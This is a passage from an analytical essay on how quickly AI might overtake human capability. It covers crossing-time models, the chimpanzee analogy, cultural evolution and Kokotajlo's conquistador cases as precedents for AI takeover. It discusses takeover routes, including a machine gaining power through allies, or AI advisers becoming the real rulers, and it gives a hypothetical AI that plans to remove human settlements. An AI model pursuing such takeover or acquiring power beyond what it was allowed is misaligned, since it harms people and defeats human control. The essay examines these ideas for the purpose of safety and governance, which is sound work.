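The Finnish figures nevertheless agree with the Swedish ones that intelligence helps people to get ahead but leaves most of the differences in their success unexplained, which is the point relevant to claim 2. The average score among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners was only in the 80th percentile, and many of these men scored well below that.

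Invention depends on techne more directly than pay does, and its link with intelligence looks stronger. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents by Aghion and three colleagues, in which less than 1 per cent of the men who scored below the median for visuospatial reasoning were inventors. The share was higher among men with the highest score, but still only about 7 per cent.

Claim 2 is therefore plausible, at least if the equipment and staff that people command count towards their techne. Of two people with similar test scores, one can control a hundred times the resources of the other. However, none of these studies measures how much techne varies between people, and a large part of what they measure comes from the positions people hold.

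### How long the crossing would take

Suppose that claim 2 is true and techne varies a great deal. Whether a machine would then take a long time to overtake humans depends on how its own techne grows. Let $R$ be the ratio between the highest and lowest human techne, and suppose that a machine starts at the bottom and doubles its techne every $d$ months. After one doubling it has twice the lowest level, after two it has four times, and so on. It reaches the top after $\log_2 R$ doublings, so the crossing takes

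$$T = d \log_2 R$$

months. The following table uses a doubling time of four months, which is only an illustration, since measured doubling times for AI depend on what one measures. For comparison, the last column imagines a machine that gains the same amount of techne every year, just enough to cross an eightfold range in the first year.

| Human range | Doublings needed | Time if techne doubles every four months | Time if techne grows by a fixed amount |
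|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3 | 12 months | 1 year |
| 64-fold | 6 | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1,000-fold | about 10 | about 40 months | about 143 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | about 20 | about 80 months | about 143,000 years |

If the machine improved by a fixed amount each year, Jebari and Lundborg would clearly be right, because a thousandfold range would take about 143 times as long to cross as an eightfold one. If it improved exponentially, the wider range would take only a little over three times as long, because the crossing time is proportional to the logarithm of the range's width.

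Growth need not be exactly exponential either. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the machine would cross a thousandfold range in about 26 months, and any range, however wide, within 40. If each doubling instead took 25 per cent longer than the one before, an eightfold range would take about 15 months and a thousandfold range about 11 years.

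The argument for a slow transition thus needs a premise about growth as well as one about variance. Philosophers disagree about the growth premises behind a fast transition. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the idea of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions with too little support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses this kind of criticism and finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improving AI could change in ways that matter for safety within a short time. Neither conclusion implies that the transition will last for decades, so anyone who predicts that it will needs to support their own assumptions about growth.

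Human techne would probably also rise during the crossing, partly because people would be using AI. If it doubled every 12 months while the machine's doubled every four, the ratio of machine to human techne would double every six months. An eightfold range would take 18 months to cross, and a thousandfold range five years. If human techne doubled as fast as the machine's, the machine would never catch up.

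Whether 40 months counts as "prolonged" depends on what it is compared with. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A 40-month crossing would be moderate by that standard. It would give engineers time to run many tests, but it might not be long enough for governments to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force.

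These calculations all assume that techne grows smoothly, but the Swedish executives show that it can also jump. Someone who moves from a small company to a large one may control 100 times the assets on his first day without having become more able. The seven years of data that Adams and colleagues used include 1,683 executives who ran more than one company. If techne varies so much among humans because their positions vary, then a machine could cross much of the human range as soon as someone gives it a better position. A firm could give a model its bank accounts, laboratories and customer lists in an afternoon. The wide spread that is supposed to slow the machine down would then partly reflect how much its owner can give it at once.

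### Time and control

Even if the transition takes many years, people would still have to notice the danger, agree on a response, and be willing and able to carry it out. Carbon dioxide has been building up in the atmosphere for more than a century, and scientists have measured it continuously since 1958, but its slow rise did not by itself lead people to stop burning coal. People can also control some fast processes by preparing for them. An airbag has to inflate within a fraction of a second, and it works because engineers designed it long before the crash.

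In their abstract, Jebari and Lundborg claim only that human organisations *could* control AI. That supports their practical advice, since working on control makes sense even with only a fair chance of success, but it does not show that organisations will control AI. As a machine becomes more useful, its owner has more reason to rely on it and give it access, so the same progress that should worry people also gives them an incentive to continue.

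Even if machines overtake humans slowly on average, they may do so sooner in the abilities that matter most. Techne includes many abilities, and a machine is unlikely to be equally good at all of them. Suppose that all of a machine's abilities double every four months, but that it starts out eight times closer to the best humans at breaking into computers than at anything else. It will overtake them at breaking into computers a year before it overtakes them at anything else. An organisation that judged the machine by its overall performance would think it still had plenty of time.

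A machine that doubles its techne every four months will have eight times the techne of the most capable human a year after catching up with that person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument about cognitive labour, the total amount of thinking that goes into research and other work. It estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour and will probably continue to do so after AI surpasses people.

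If human cognitive labour grows by 4 per cent a year and AI cognitive labour grows 500 times as fast, AI labour grows by 2,000 per cent a year, becoming 21 times as large. Starting from 1 per cent of the human total, AI would catch up in about 18 months. A year later, it would be doing about 20 times as much cognitive work as all of humanity. Cognitive labour isn't the same as techne, and research also needs experiments, which may not speed up as much. But a transition that seemed manageable until AI caught up could seem much less so soon afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that such a period would bring consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, which would leave little room for learning from mistakes.

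A follow-up paper by Jebari and Lundborg, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on a slow transition. It uses "intelligence" in the wide sense and examines whether a specialised machine could suddenly become a general agent, one that acts in many kinds of situation. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. AlphaZero "wants" to arrange the pieces on a board into a winning position, and from this it can derive narrower aims, such as advancing a particular pawn. But it doesn't "want" to win chess matches in general, which might lead it to try to persuade people to play against it.

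The paper calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with a belief about where to find salad, it gives the rabbit a reason to go there. The paper argues that a machine can learn new beliefs from the world but can get new desires only from its existing ones or from an outside source, such as a programmer. An unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so AlphaZero would never begin to make paperclips, however good it became at chess. General agency would have to come from people or from something like natural selection, and people can monitor what they build. The paper concludes that monitoring and guiding the development of AI is feasible and desirable.

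If this is correct, it rules out only one route to a dangerous machine. A developer could still create a general agent, deliberately or by accident. The paper illustrates the accidental case with an "Iron Ore AI" instructed to produce pig iron from ore. Its makers think of it as a specialised tool because it is not yet very intelligent. As it improves, it discovers that a lot of ore lies under human settlements and starts planning to remove the settlements. The paper considers such a mistake unlikely because only someone who wanted a general agent would build one, but it defers the full argument. This reasoning is less reassuring now that companies deliberately develop AI agents for a wide range of tasks.

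### Notes, calculators, speed and copies

The argument for a slow transition also assumes that a machine's intelligence can be distinguished from its techne. For humans, the skull is usually a convenient boundary. The convention from the robot-suit example, which counts only the trained model and its hardware as the machine, gives a similar boundary for AI, but it is hard to apply in some cases.

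A woman who keeps a notebook can solve longer problems than she could in her head, because she does not have to remember every intermediate result. She loses this advantage if she loses the notebook, so the notebook is part of her techne. An AI model can also write down intermediate steps as it works on a problem. These become part of the text it uses to produce the next step, and it would often do worse without them. Most people would probably call this text thinking when the model writes it for the problem at hand, and note-taking when the model saves it in a file and returns to it a week later, though the two differ mainly in how long the text lasts.

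The division of labour is clearer with a calculator. Anyone can use one to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but having one doesn't make them more intelligent. An AI model that sends the numbers to a calculator program is also using a tool. If the model learned to multiply large numbers during training, the skill is its own. A model can also write a program and then run it, so that the model supplies the intelligence to write the program and the program does the arithmetic. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which of these had happened.

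Faster thinking raises a different problem, since it requires no new kind of thought. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and compares what participants would experience with what human observers would. If a university of simulated scholars all ran 1,000 times as fast as ordinary people, they would find one another no cleverer than before, but human observers would see them do a century's work in about five weeks. One way to separate speed from intelligence is to give the slower thinker more time. If an ordinary scholar could reach the same result in a hundred years, the difference was speed, but if she could never reach it, there must be some other difference as well. In a conflict or a race, however, she would not have that extra time, so all of the simulated scholars' extra speed counts towards techne.

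Running many copies of a model can provide a similar advantage. A company might run one copy for 1,000 days or 1,000 copies for one day. If the job is to check 1,000 separate contracts, both arrangements do the same work, but the second finishes almost three years earlier. Most of the copies would have nothing useful to do on a long proof in which every step depends on the last. Human teams face the same limitation, which is a reason to treat copies as organisation rather than intelligence. But some AI systems routinely divide a problem among several copies and combine the results into a single answer, which looks to a user like one machine thinking harder.

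The most difficult case is a model trained on recorded human knowledge. The modern physicist left her journals behind when she woke up in 1540. A language model sent back with a computer and a generator would bring much of their contents with it. It could not make a transistor either, but it would know far more chemistry, medicine and metallurgy than any one person. Under the convention, this knowledge is part of the machine, although a human would have to get most of it from libraries and other people.

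*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats knowledge and intelligence as separate contributors to competence, since someone can be intelligent but uneducated, or highly educated but unintelligent. It draws on Ackerman's distinction in cognitive science between intelligence as process, meaning efficiency of reasoning, and intelligence as knowledge. The distinction helps describe what a model has gained from its training data. It is also useful in practice, because a developer might be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model without making it worse at reasoning.

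The distinction is harder to apply in an experiment. To measure how well a model reasons without inherited knowledge, researchers would need problems for which nothing in its training was useful, but a model trained on much of the written record will have seen something relevant to most problems. They can't compare it with an untrained version of itself either, because an untrained model can hardly do anything.

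Training on human knowledge also weakens the case for a slow transition. The crossing-time calculation started the machine at the bottom of the human range, but a model trained on much of what people have written down starts higher, at least for tasks that depend mostly on knowledge. A thousandfold range is about ten doublings. If the model starts five doublings up, the crossing takes 20 months instead of 40.

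### "Superintelligent" or "super-equipped"

Several of these cases involve advantages that people often give as reasons to expect superintelligence. Machines will think faster, remember more, share what they learn and run in many copies. One criticism of the word "superintelligent" is that such a system would instead be "super-equipped", because it would do the same kinds of thinking as humans with better resources. On this view, it would be like a crane, which lifts in the same sense as a person does but can lift heavier things.

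The criticism also claims that a mind has only a limited number of basic ways to deal with missing information, scarce resources and conflicting demands. Once it uses all of them well, extra computing power lets it do more but adds no new kind of intelligence. On this view, humans could in principle understand any valuable idea if someone explained it patiently enough. The dangers of AI would then be familiar faults, such as pursuing a badly chosen goal, on a larger scale and at a higher speed. People could study and correct such faults, but they are more likely to give up if they think they face a superior mind they cannot understand.

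The criticism is right that many of these advantages come from equipment. If a machine outperforms a research department because it has 10,000 copies and a large data centre, calling it superintelligent makes it easy to overlook the copies and the data centre. But a large enough difference in degree would satisfy Bostrom's definition, which does not require a new kind of thinking.

The claim about explanation is also weaker than it sounds. A strong chess player can often explain to a beginner, move by move, why the beginner lost. The beginner may understand everything but will still lose the next game, because understanding a good move is much easier than finding one. Similarly, humans might be able to understand every step of a machine's plan afterward without being able to anticipate any of it. The limit on the number of basic ways of thinking is even more speculative. If it exists, it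 still leaves open how much better than humans a machine could become at using them.

Another reply is that the distinction between intelligence and equipment breaks down for a system that can be copied, because there may be almost no gap between having one intelligent machine and having an organisation of them. A brilliant engineer who wants a team of 10,000 has to find the people, pay them, train them and persuade them to cooperate, which could take her whole career. The owner of an equally capable AI model needs only enough computers to run the copies. The copies already know everything the original knew, and they will probably want much the same things unless their instructions differ.

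This reply also matters for the speed of the transition. If 10,000 copies of a model had 10,000 times the techne of one, starting them up would have the same effect as about 13 doublings, or 53 months of growth at one doubling every four months. That greatly overstates the effect, because copies interfere with each other. If their techne grew only with the square root of their number, 10,000 copies would have 100 times the techne of one, which is still equivalent to about 27 months of growth. The jump would be smaller if the owner had already been running thousands of copies of an earlier version. But if that version was too unreliable for the work, its copies added little, and a modest improvement could make all of them useful at about the same time.

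The reply is weaker against the other parts of techne. Copying a model doesn't copy the chips it runs on, the electricity, the laboratory or anyone's permission to use them. An owner can start 10,000 copies in an afternoon only if someone has already manufactured, bought and powered the computers to run them. The distinction between intelligence and equipment is therefore still useful for deciding what to control, because people can count, tax or refuse to supply chips and laboratories.

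## Brains, culture and weapons in human history

Humans are weaker than chimpanzees, yet wild chimpanzees now survive only where humans leave them enough forest. Clearer Thinking (2023), a website about reasoning and decisions, makes the usual argument that humans owe their power over the world to intelligence, learning and coordination, so if people build machines that are better at all three, humans might one day be in the chimpanzees' position.

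Yudkowsky argued for the first half of this analogy in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He compares early humans with lions and wolves. Humans had no claws, armour or venom, and nobody watching them on the savanna would have guessed that their descendants would manipulate DNA or walk on the Moon. In his view, people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that intelligence produced guns. When people ask where an AI would get money, he similarly replies that early humans had none and their descendants had to invent it.

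In this account, brains produced all the tools. But the tools took a very long time to appear, and critics of the analogy begin their argument with that delay.

### Power that came late

The writer David Chapman objects that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which he attributes to cultural evolution. Human power rose again with the industrial revolution, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence.

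Vinding (2020) develops the same reply in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and don't improve on their ancestors' inventions, whereas modern humans have physics, power stations and libraries. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and points out that most of the change happened between early humans and modern ones. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but they had nobody to teach them.

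Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on which difference one wants to explain. A chimpanzee and a child raised in the same house end up with very different abilities, and the cause must be in their bodies, mostly their brains. A person born 50,000 years ago and a person born today probably have equally good brains, so the difference in their abilities must have another cause. The present gap between humans and chimpanzees combines these two differences. The analogy relies on attributing the whole gap to brains, and then predicting that another improvement in brains would have as large an effect.

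Vinding also argues that a zero-to-one step can happen only once. Physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only refine the prediction. Vinding adds that humans would not find a superintelligence as incomprehensible as goldfish find humans, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have whole sciences of the mind. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would be beyond all human understanding, but a weaker reason to expect humans to hold their own against them, since people, like the chess beginner, can understand a move they could never have found.

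Vinding also uses chess as evidence against the picture in which the village idiot and Einstein stand close together on a scale that stretches far beyond them. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and a perfect player's rating is estimated at around 3,600. The human range covers about 2,500 points, with only about 700 above it. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

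The example shows that human ability can range widely, but strong players have studied other people's recorded games, so part of that range reflects culture. The rules of chess also limit how far any player can surpass humans, and no comparable limit is known for designing weapons or persuading people. Even 700 points is a very large lead, since by Vinding's own figures the best human would score only about 1.5 per cent against the perfect player.

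In a separate critique of the case for prioritising AI, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. That is surely true on the first morning, but after 20 years such people might have built better machines. Vinding expects fairly tight limits on such improvements, because much of our machinery already achieves 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows.

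### Young children and apes

If the human advantage were simply a better all-purpose brain, humans should beat apes at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction against the cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and use them to acquire most of their other mental abilities. If that hypothesis is right, very young children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already far better at social tasks.

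The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children had not yet learned to read or gone to school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, understand a hint, or copy a demonstrated solution to a problem. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests.

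| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling which tools would work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

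The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were much better at using the stick. The children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. This pattern fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis and contradicts the idea that humans have a uniform advantage.

Much of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which had only three trials per participant. On the other two social scales, the children average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49 per cent. That gap is still large, but roughly half the published one.

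The children also beat the apes at physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause, for example that a rattling cup must contain the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore raise the alternative possibility that humans have a general talent for inferring hidden causes, of which understanding other minds is just one use. Such a talent would be closer to intelligence in the ordinary sense.

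The ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Adult humans would do far better on the physical tasks, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from growing up. Separating the two would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical.

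Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. They were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes, which have much bigger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Perhaps brain size matters less than people suppose. But the tests may also be too easy or too coarse to detect real differences in general intelligence, in which case the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it seems.

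### How a population keeps its skills

Cumulative culture is the stock of knowledge and tools that people build up over generations, beyond what any one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that it depends on how many people learn from one another as well as on how clever they are. His best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that Tasmanian societies lost a series of valuable skills over roughly the next 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, warm clothing and fishing spears.

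Henrich's explanation is a model of copying. In each generation, everyone tries to learn a skill from the person who is best at it. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few surpass her through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill then changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where

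- $\bar z$ is the average level of skill;
- $\alpha$ is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, which is larger for more difficult skills;
- $\beta$ is how much learners' results vary;
- $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another.

A larger population has more chances of producing an exceptional learner, so a skill can survive only if $N$ is above a minimum. Setting the change to zero gives that minimum as $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If $\alpha$ is six times $\beta$ for a simple skill and nine times $\beta$ for a difficult one, the simple skill needs about 230 people and the difficult one about 4,550. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) gives the Tasmanian population in the 18th century as about 4,000. With these invented values, the Tasmanians would keep improving at the simple skill and lose a little of the difficult one in every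 generation.

If this is what happened, the Tasmanians' techne fell while their intelligence stayed the same, which would separate the two about as cleanly as history could. But archaeologists and anthropologists dispute both the loss and the explanation. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record that found the Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* credits the anthropologist Dwight Read with another objection, that some small populations maintain very complex technologies.

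Tests of the general idea have had mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding peoples. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing planes from one, two or four members of the previous generation. Of these groups, only those who saw one person's planes improved over the generations, possibly because the others had too much to remember. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's planes. However, paper planes are easy to make by trial and error, and learning from four people is very different from living in a population of thousands.

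In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen found that Henrich's model mostly holds under more conservative assumptions, but he later became a leading critic of its use in archaeology. When Henrich and many co-signers defended the importance of population size, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016) that they had never denied it outright. They objected to archaeologists using population size to explain particular changes in the record. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes had also found, in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), that population has a much smaller effect under a different definition of complexity, and that the available evidence can't show which definition is right. Defenders reply that critics often count only the people within a group and ignore how much contact it has with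 its neighbours.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation makes people lose technology. But the past 300 years of European history alone would be enough to support the wider claim that techne can change a great deal while brains stay the same.

Henrich's model suggests that a population of identical AI copies would be much better at keeping knowledge than at adding to it, unless something made the copies differ. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so $\alpha$ is close to zero, and even a few copies would lose almost no knowledge from one generation to the next. But if identical copies also tend to try the same things, $\beta$ is small as well, and they produce few improvements to pass on. Adding more copies would help only modestly, because going from 4,000 learners to a million raises the term in brackets only from about 8.9 to 14.4. Henrich designed the model for crafts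 such as making spears, so these figures are not a forecast.

### A threshold for culture

Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy can accept nearly all of this. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to accumulate a culture, and no amount of schooling would make one a physicist. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding quotes a version of this argument from a discussion of his views. The speaker claims that there is a threshold of intelligence between chimpanzees and humans, above which a species can "reap all the benefits from culture". A modest improvement in brains could then have had enormous consequences by allowing culture to begin. The speaker adds that there might be a similar threshold at which a machine could begin to improve itself explosively.

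Vinding replies that no single quantity crossed a threshold. Building a culture took hands, vocal cords and an upright walk as well as several different mental abilities, and how much people gain from their culture still depends partly on things unrelated to intelligence, such as good looks. Herrmann's results support him in part, since the children were far ahead in some abilities and behind in others. But the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity. If several abilities had to come together before culture could accumulate, there was still a threshold, and brains were a large part of what humans needed to cross it.

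Culture may also have improved brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo-living orangutans of two species. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are sociable and have many chances to learn from one another, while Bornean ones are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, even though both lived in similar zoos. We would expect this if a good brain is more useful to animals that can learn from others, because evolution would then favour better brains in those animals. The result is only suggestive, since two species can differ for many other reasons, but it fits the view that brains and culture improved each other. If they did, human power came from the two together, and it makes little sense to ask which of them was responsible.

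With the threshold argument, the analogy works as an account of the past. The analogy is less useful as a prediction, because present-day AI models already use language and learn from what people have written, which puts them on the human side of the threshold. Expecting another jump of the same size requires a reason to think there is a second threshold, and the history of one species can't provide that reason.

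Vinding replies that machines can't repeat a zero-to-one step, but humans have overpowered other humans without such a step.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and took several of the most important. Both sides in each of these wars had language, farming and technology that had accumulated over thousands of years, and nobody has shown any difference in intelligence between them.

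In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses these campaigns to argue against the assumption that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He argues that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning only moderately better than its opponents'. The table below lists the main advantages separately.

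| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | Steel, horses and guns, which the Aztecs lacked | The same, against the Incas | Ships with heavy guns, against opponents who also had steel and gunpowder |
| **Experience** | Earlier Spanish conquests in the Canaries and the Caribbean | The example of Cortés | A century of Portuguese forts and raids around Africa |
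| **Disease** | Smallpox broke out during the war | An epidemic probably helped to start a civil war before he arrived | No comparable role |
| **Local allies** | Almost the whole army by the end | Inca factions and subject peoples | Some local rulers and troops |

Kokotajlo thinks weapons mattered but were not enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list he made before reading the histories, he ranked steel armour as Cortés's most important technology, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though with only 20 per cent confidence in the exact order. Others consider the gap in weapons overwhelming. A few dozen horsemen could scatter thousands of foot soldiers who had never faced cavalry,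 and the Incas won more battles once they had learned to fight it.

Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. The Spaniards had seen how to turn a region's peoples against one another and how to rule through a captive king. Pizarro's seizure of Atahualpa followed Cortés's seizure of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma, while Atahualpa apparently never imagined that so few men would dare to try it. By contrast, when Japan faced far better armed Western fleets in the 1850s, its rulers knew what had happened to China, and they rearmed in time to stay independent.

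However, much of the evidence for the conquerors' cunning comes from the conquerors themselves. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, observes that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and belittle the people they describe to excuse Spanish brutality. Cortés had also disobeyed his governor and badly needed to look indispensable when he wrote to the king, so he was unlikely to say so if a plan had been Tlaxcala's idea.

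Disease is the most common objection to Kokotajlo's account. Historians such as Alfred Crosby have emphasised how badly smallpox and other Old World diseases weakened American societies, which had no immunity to them. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that an empire at a tenth of its strength was still vastly bigger than a Spanish expedition. His critics answer that a society that loses nine people in ten loses much more than nine-tenths of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or bring in the harvest. Both sides use the death toll of the following century, when most of the deaths occurred. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after its people had driven the Spaniards out and before the final siege. It killed the new emperor and a large part of the population, but the city still held out for months. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might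 apply only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and said in a talk that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

The role of local allies affects his conclusion more. By the time of the siege, perhaps 98 per cent of Cortés's soldiers were indigenous. Most came from Tlaxcala and other states that hated paying tribute to the Aztecs or had been fighting them for decades. From their point of view, it was a war between Mexican powers, one of which had useful foreign allies. The five hundred Spaniards joined, and came to lead, a coalition strong enough to defeat the empire. The example mostly fits the idea that a conqueror needs more power than its opponents, as long as that power can belong to other people when the conquest starts.

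Europeans failed more often than Kokotajlo allows. He denies that he picked unusual cases, because three such successes from one corner of Europe in one period could hardly be a coincidence, and he sees few failures. But of about 300 Spaniards who marched into Florida in 1528, only four got back to Spanish territory. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture and soon learned to ride, kept much of their land until the 19th century. Afonso failed to take Aden, which guarded the Red Sea, so even the plan that Kokotajlo describes as complete by 1513 was incomplete. The successes in Mexico and Peru also took longer than the famous dates suggest. An Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

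These cases show that a lead in techne can bring conquest even when neither side is more intelligent. The kind of lead also matters a great deal. Portuguese ships were superior at sea, so Afonso could take and hold ports, but Portugal never came close to ruling the interior of India. The Spaniards had a much larger advantage over centralised empires with resentful subjects than over scattered peoples with nobody in charge.

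### What a machine would start with

The history is a poor guide to AI where a machine's starting position would differ from early humans' or the conquerors'. One difference in the machine's favour is that an AI model gets a large part of human culture during training, whereas early humans had to build theirs up over thousands of generations. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that individual intelligence by itself brings very little power, so a human-level AI without any culture would do no better than a Stone Age genius. But she thinks AI systems can probably learn most of what they need from the internet, and may absorb and share it better than people do. So Chapman's delay of several hundred thousand years gives little reason to expect a similar delay with machines.

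Inherited knowledge doesn't automatically give AI a relative advantage, because humans have it too. Grace points out that someone twice as clever as everybody else still uses the same technology as her neighbours, though she may earn more to spend on it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would also struggle to do this work alone. It would be in a much better position if it had 100,000 copies of itself and the necessary uranium.

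The chimpanzee analogy fails most clearly on access. Chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or supply their food. An AI system starts out on computers that people own, and people decide what it may do. Grace compares its position to that of a person whose power depends on whether others will employ her, pay her or listen to her. Humans could refuse an AI system these things, although they will often have reasons to grant them.

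The conquerors are a closer comparison here, because they too were few and depended on the cooperation of people who could have destroyed them. But they had the support of a country, which an ocean protected from anyone who wanted revenge. They also had experience of conquest, whereas no AI will have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that an advantage in intelligence might substitute for experience. That may be true, but his cases are not evidence for it, because none of the conquerors had such an advantage. The Aztecs and Incas also had little or no warning of what Spaniards had done elsewhere, while people have been writing about dangerous machines for more than a century.

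Kokotajlo's most useful suggestion for AI is that, rather than humans fighting a war against robots, one group of humans with AI advisers might defeat other groups until the advisers become the real rulers. Knowing about this danger in advance helps only a little. The leaders of Tlaxcala had fought the Spaniards and could see that they were dangerous, but still allied with them against the Aztecs, a danger they already knew. Rival companies or governments could reason the same way about their AI systems, even if all of them would be safer if none did.

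## How far intelligence can be turned into power

A company that owns an AI system decides whether to give it a bank account, a laboratory or authority over staff. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such choices affect risk far more than the system's intelligence does. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would obtain money, equipment and helpers anyway.

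### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into two concepts, capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They define capability less exactly, but they say that technology increases it, which brings it close to techne. Like Chapman, they attribute the power of modern people to knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. They write that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology.

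Jebari and Lundborg hoped that machines would gain techne slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, but they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, loss of control takes two steps. Greater capability first gives AI systems great power, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to ensure that even a very powerful system does not act against human interests.

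Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent an AI system's intelligence from giving it power. For example, a bank can use a model that is very good at assessing loans without letting it move money. They recommend methods from computer security and engineering, such as "least privilege" (giving a program access only to what its task requires) and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

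They also think AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI, since humans have always extended their abilities with tools. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, replies that this is true by definition, because it credits the humans with everything the AI adds. The critique uses chess as an example. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for some 20 years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the critique, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. A human who simply passed on the computer's moves could still match it, but would be in charge only in name.

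Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it, but their argument depends on chess being unusual.

### Chess, writing and medical research

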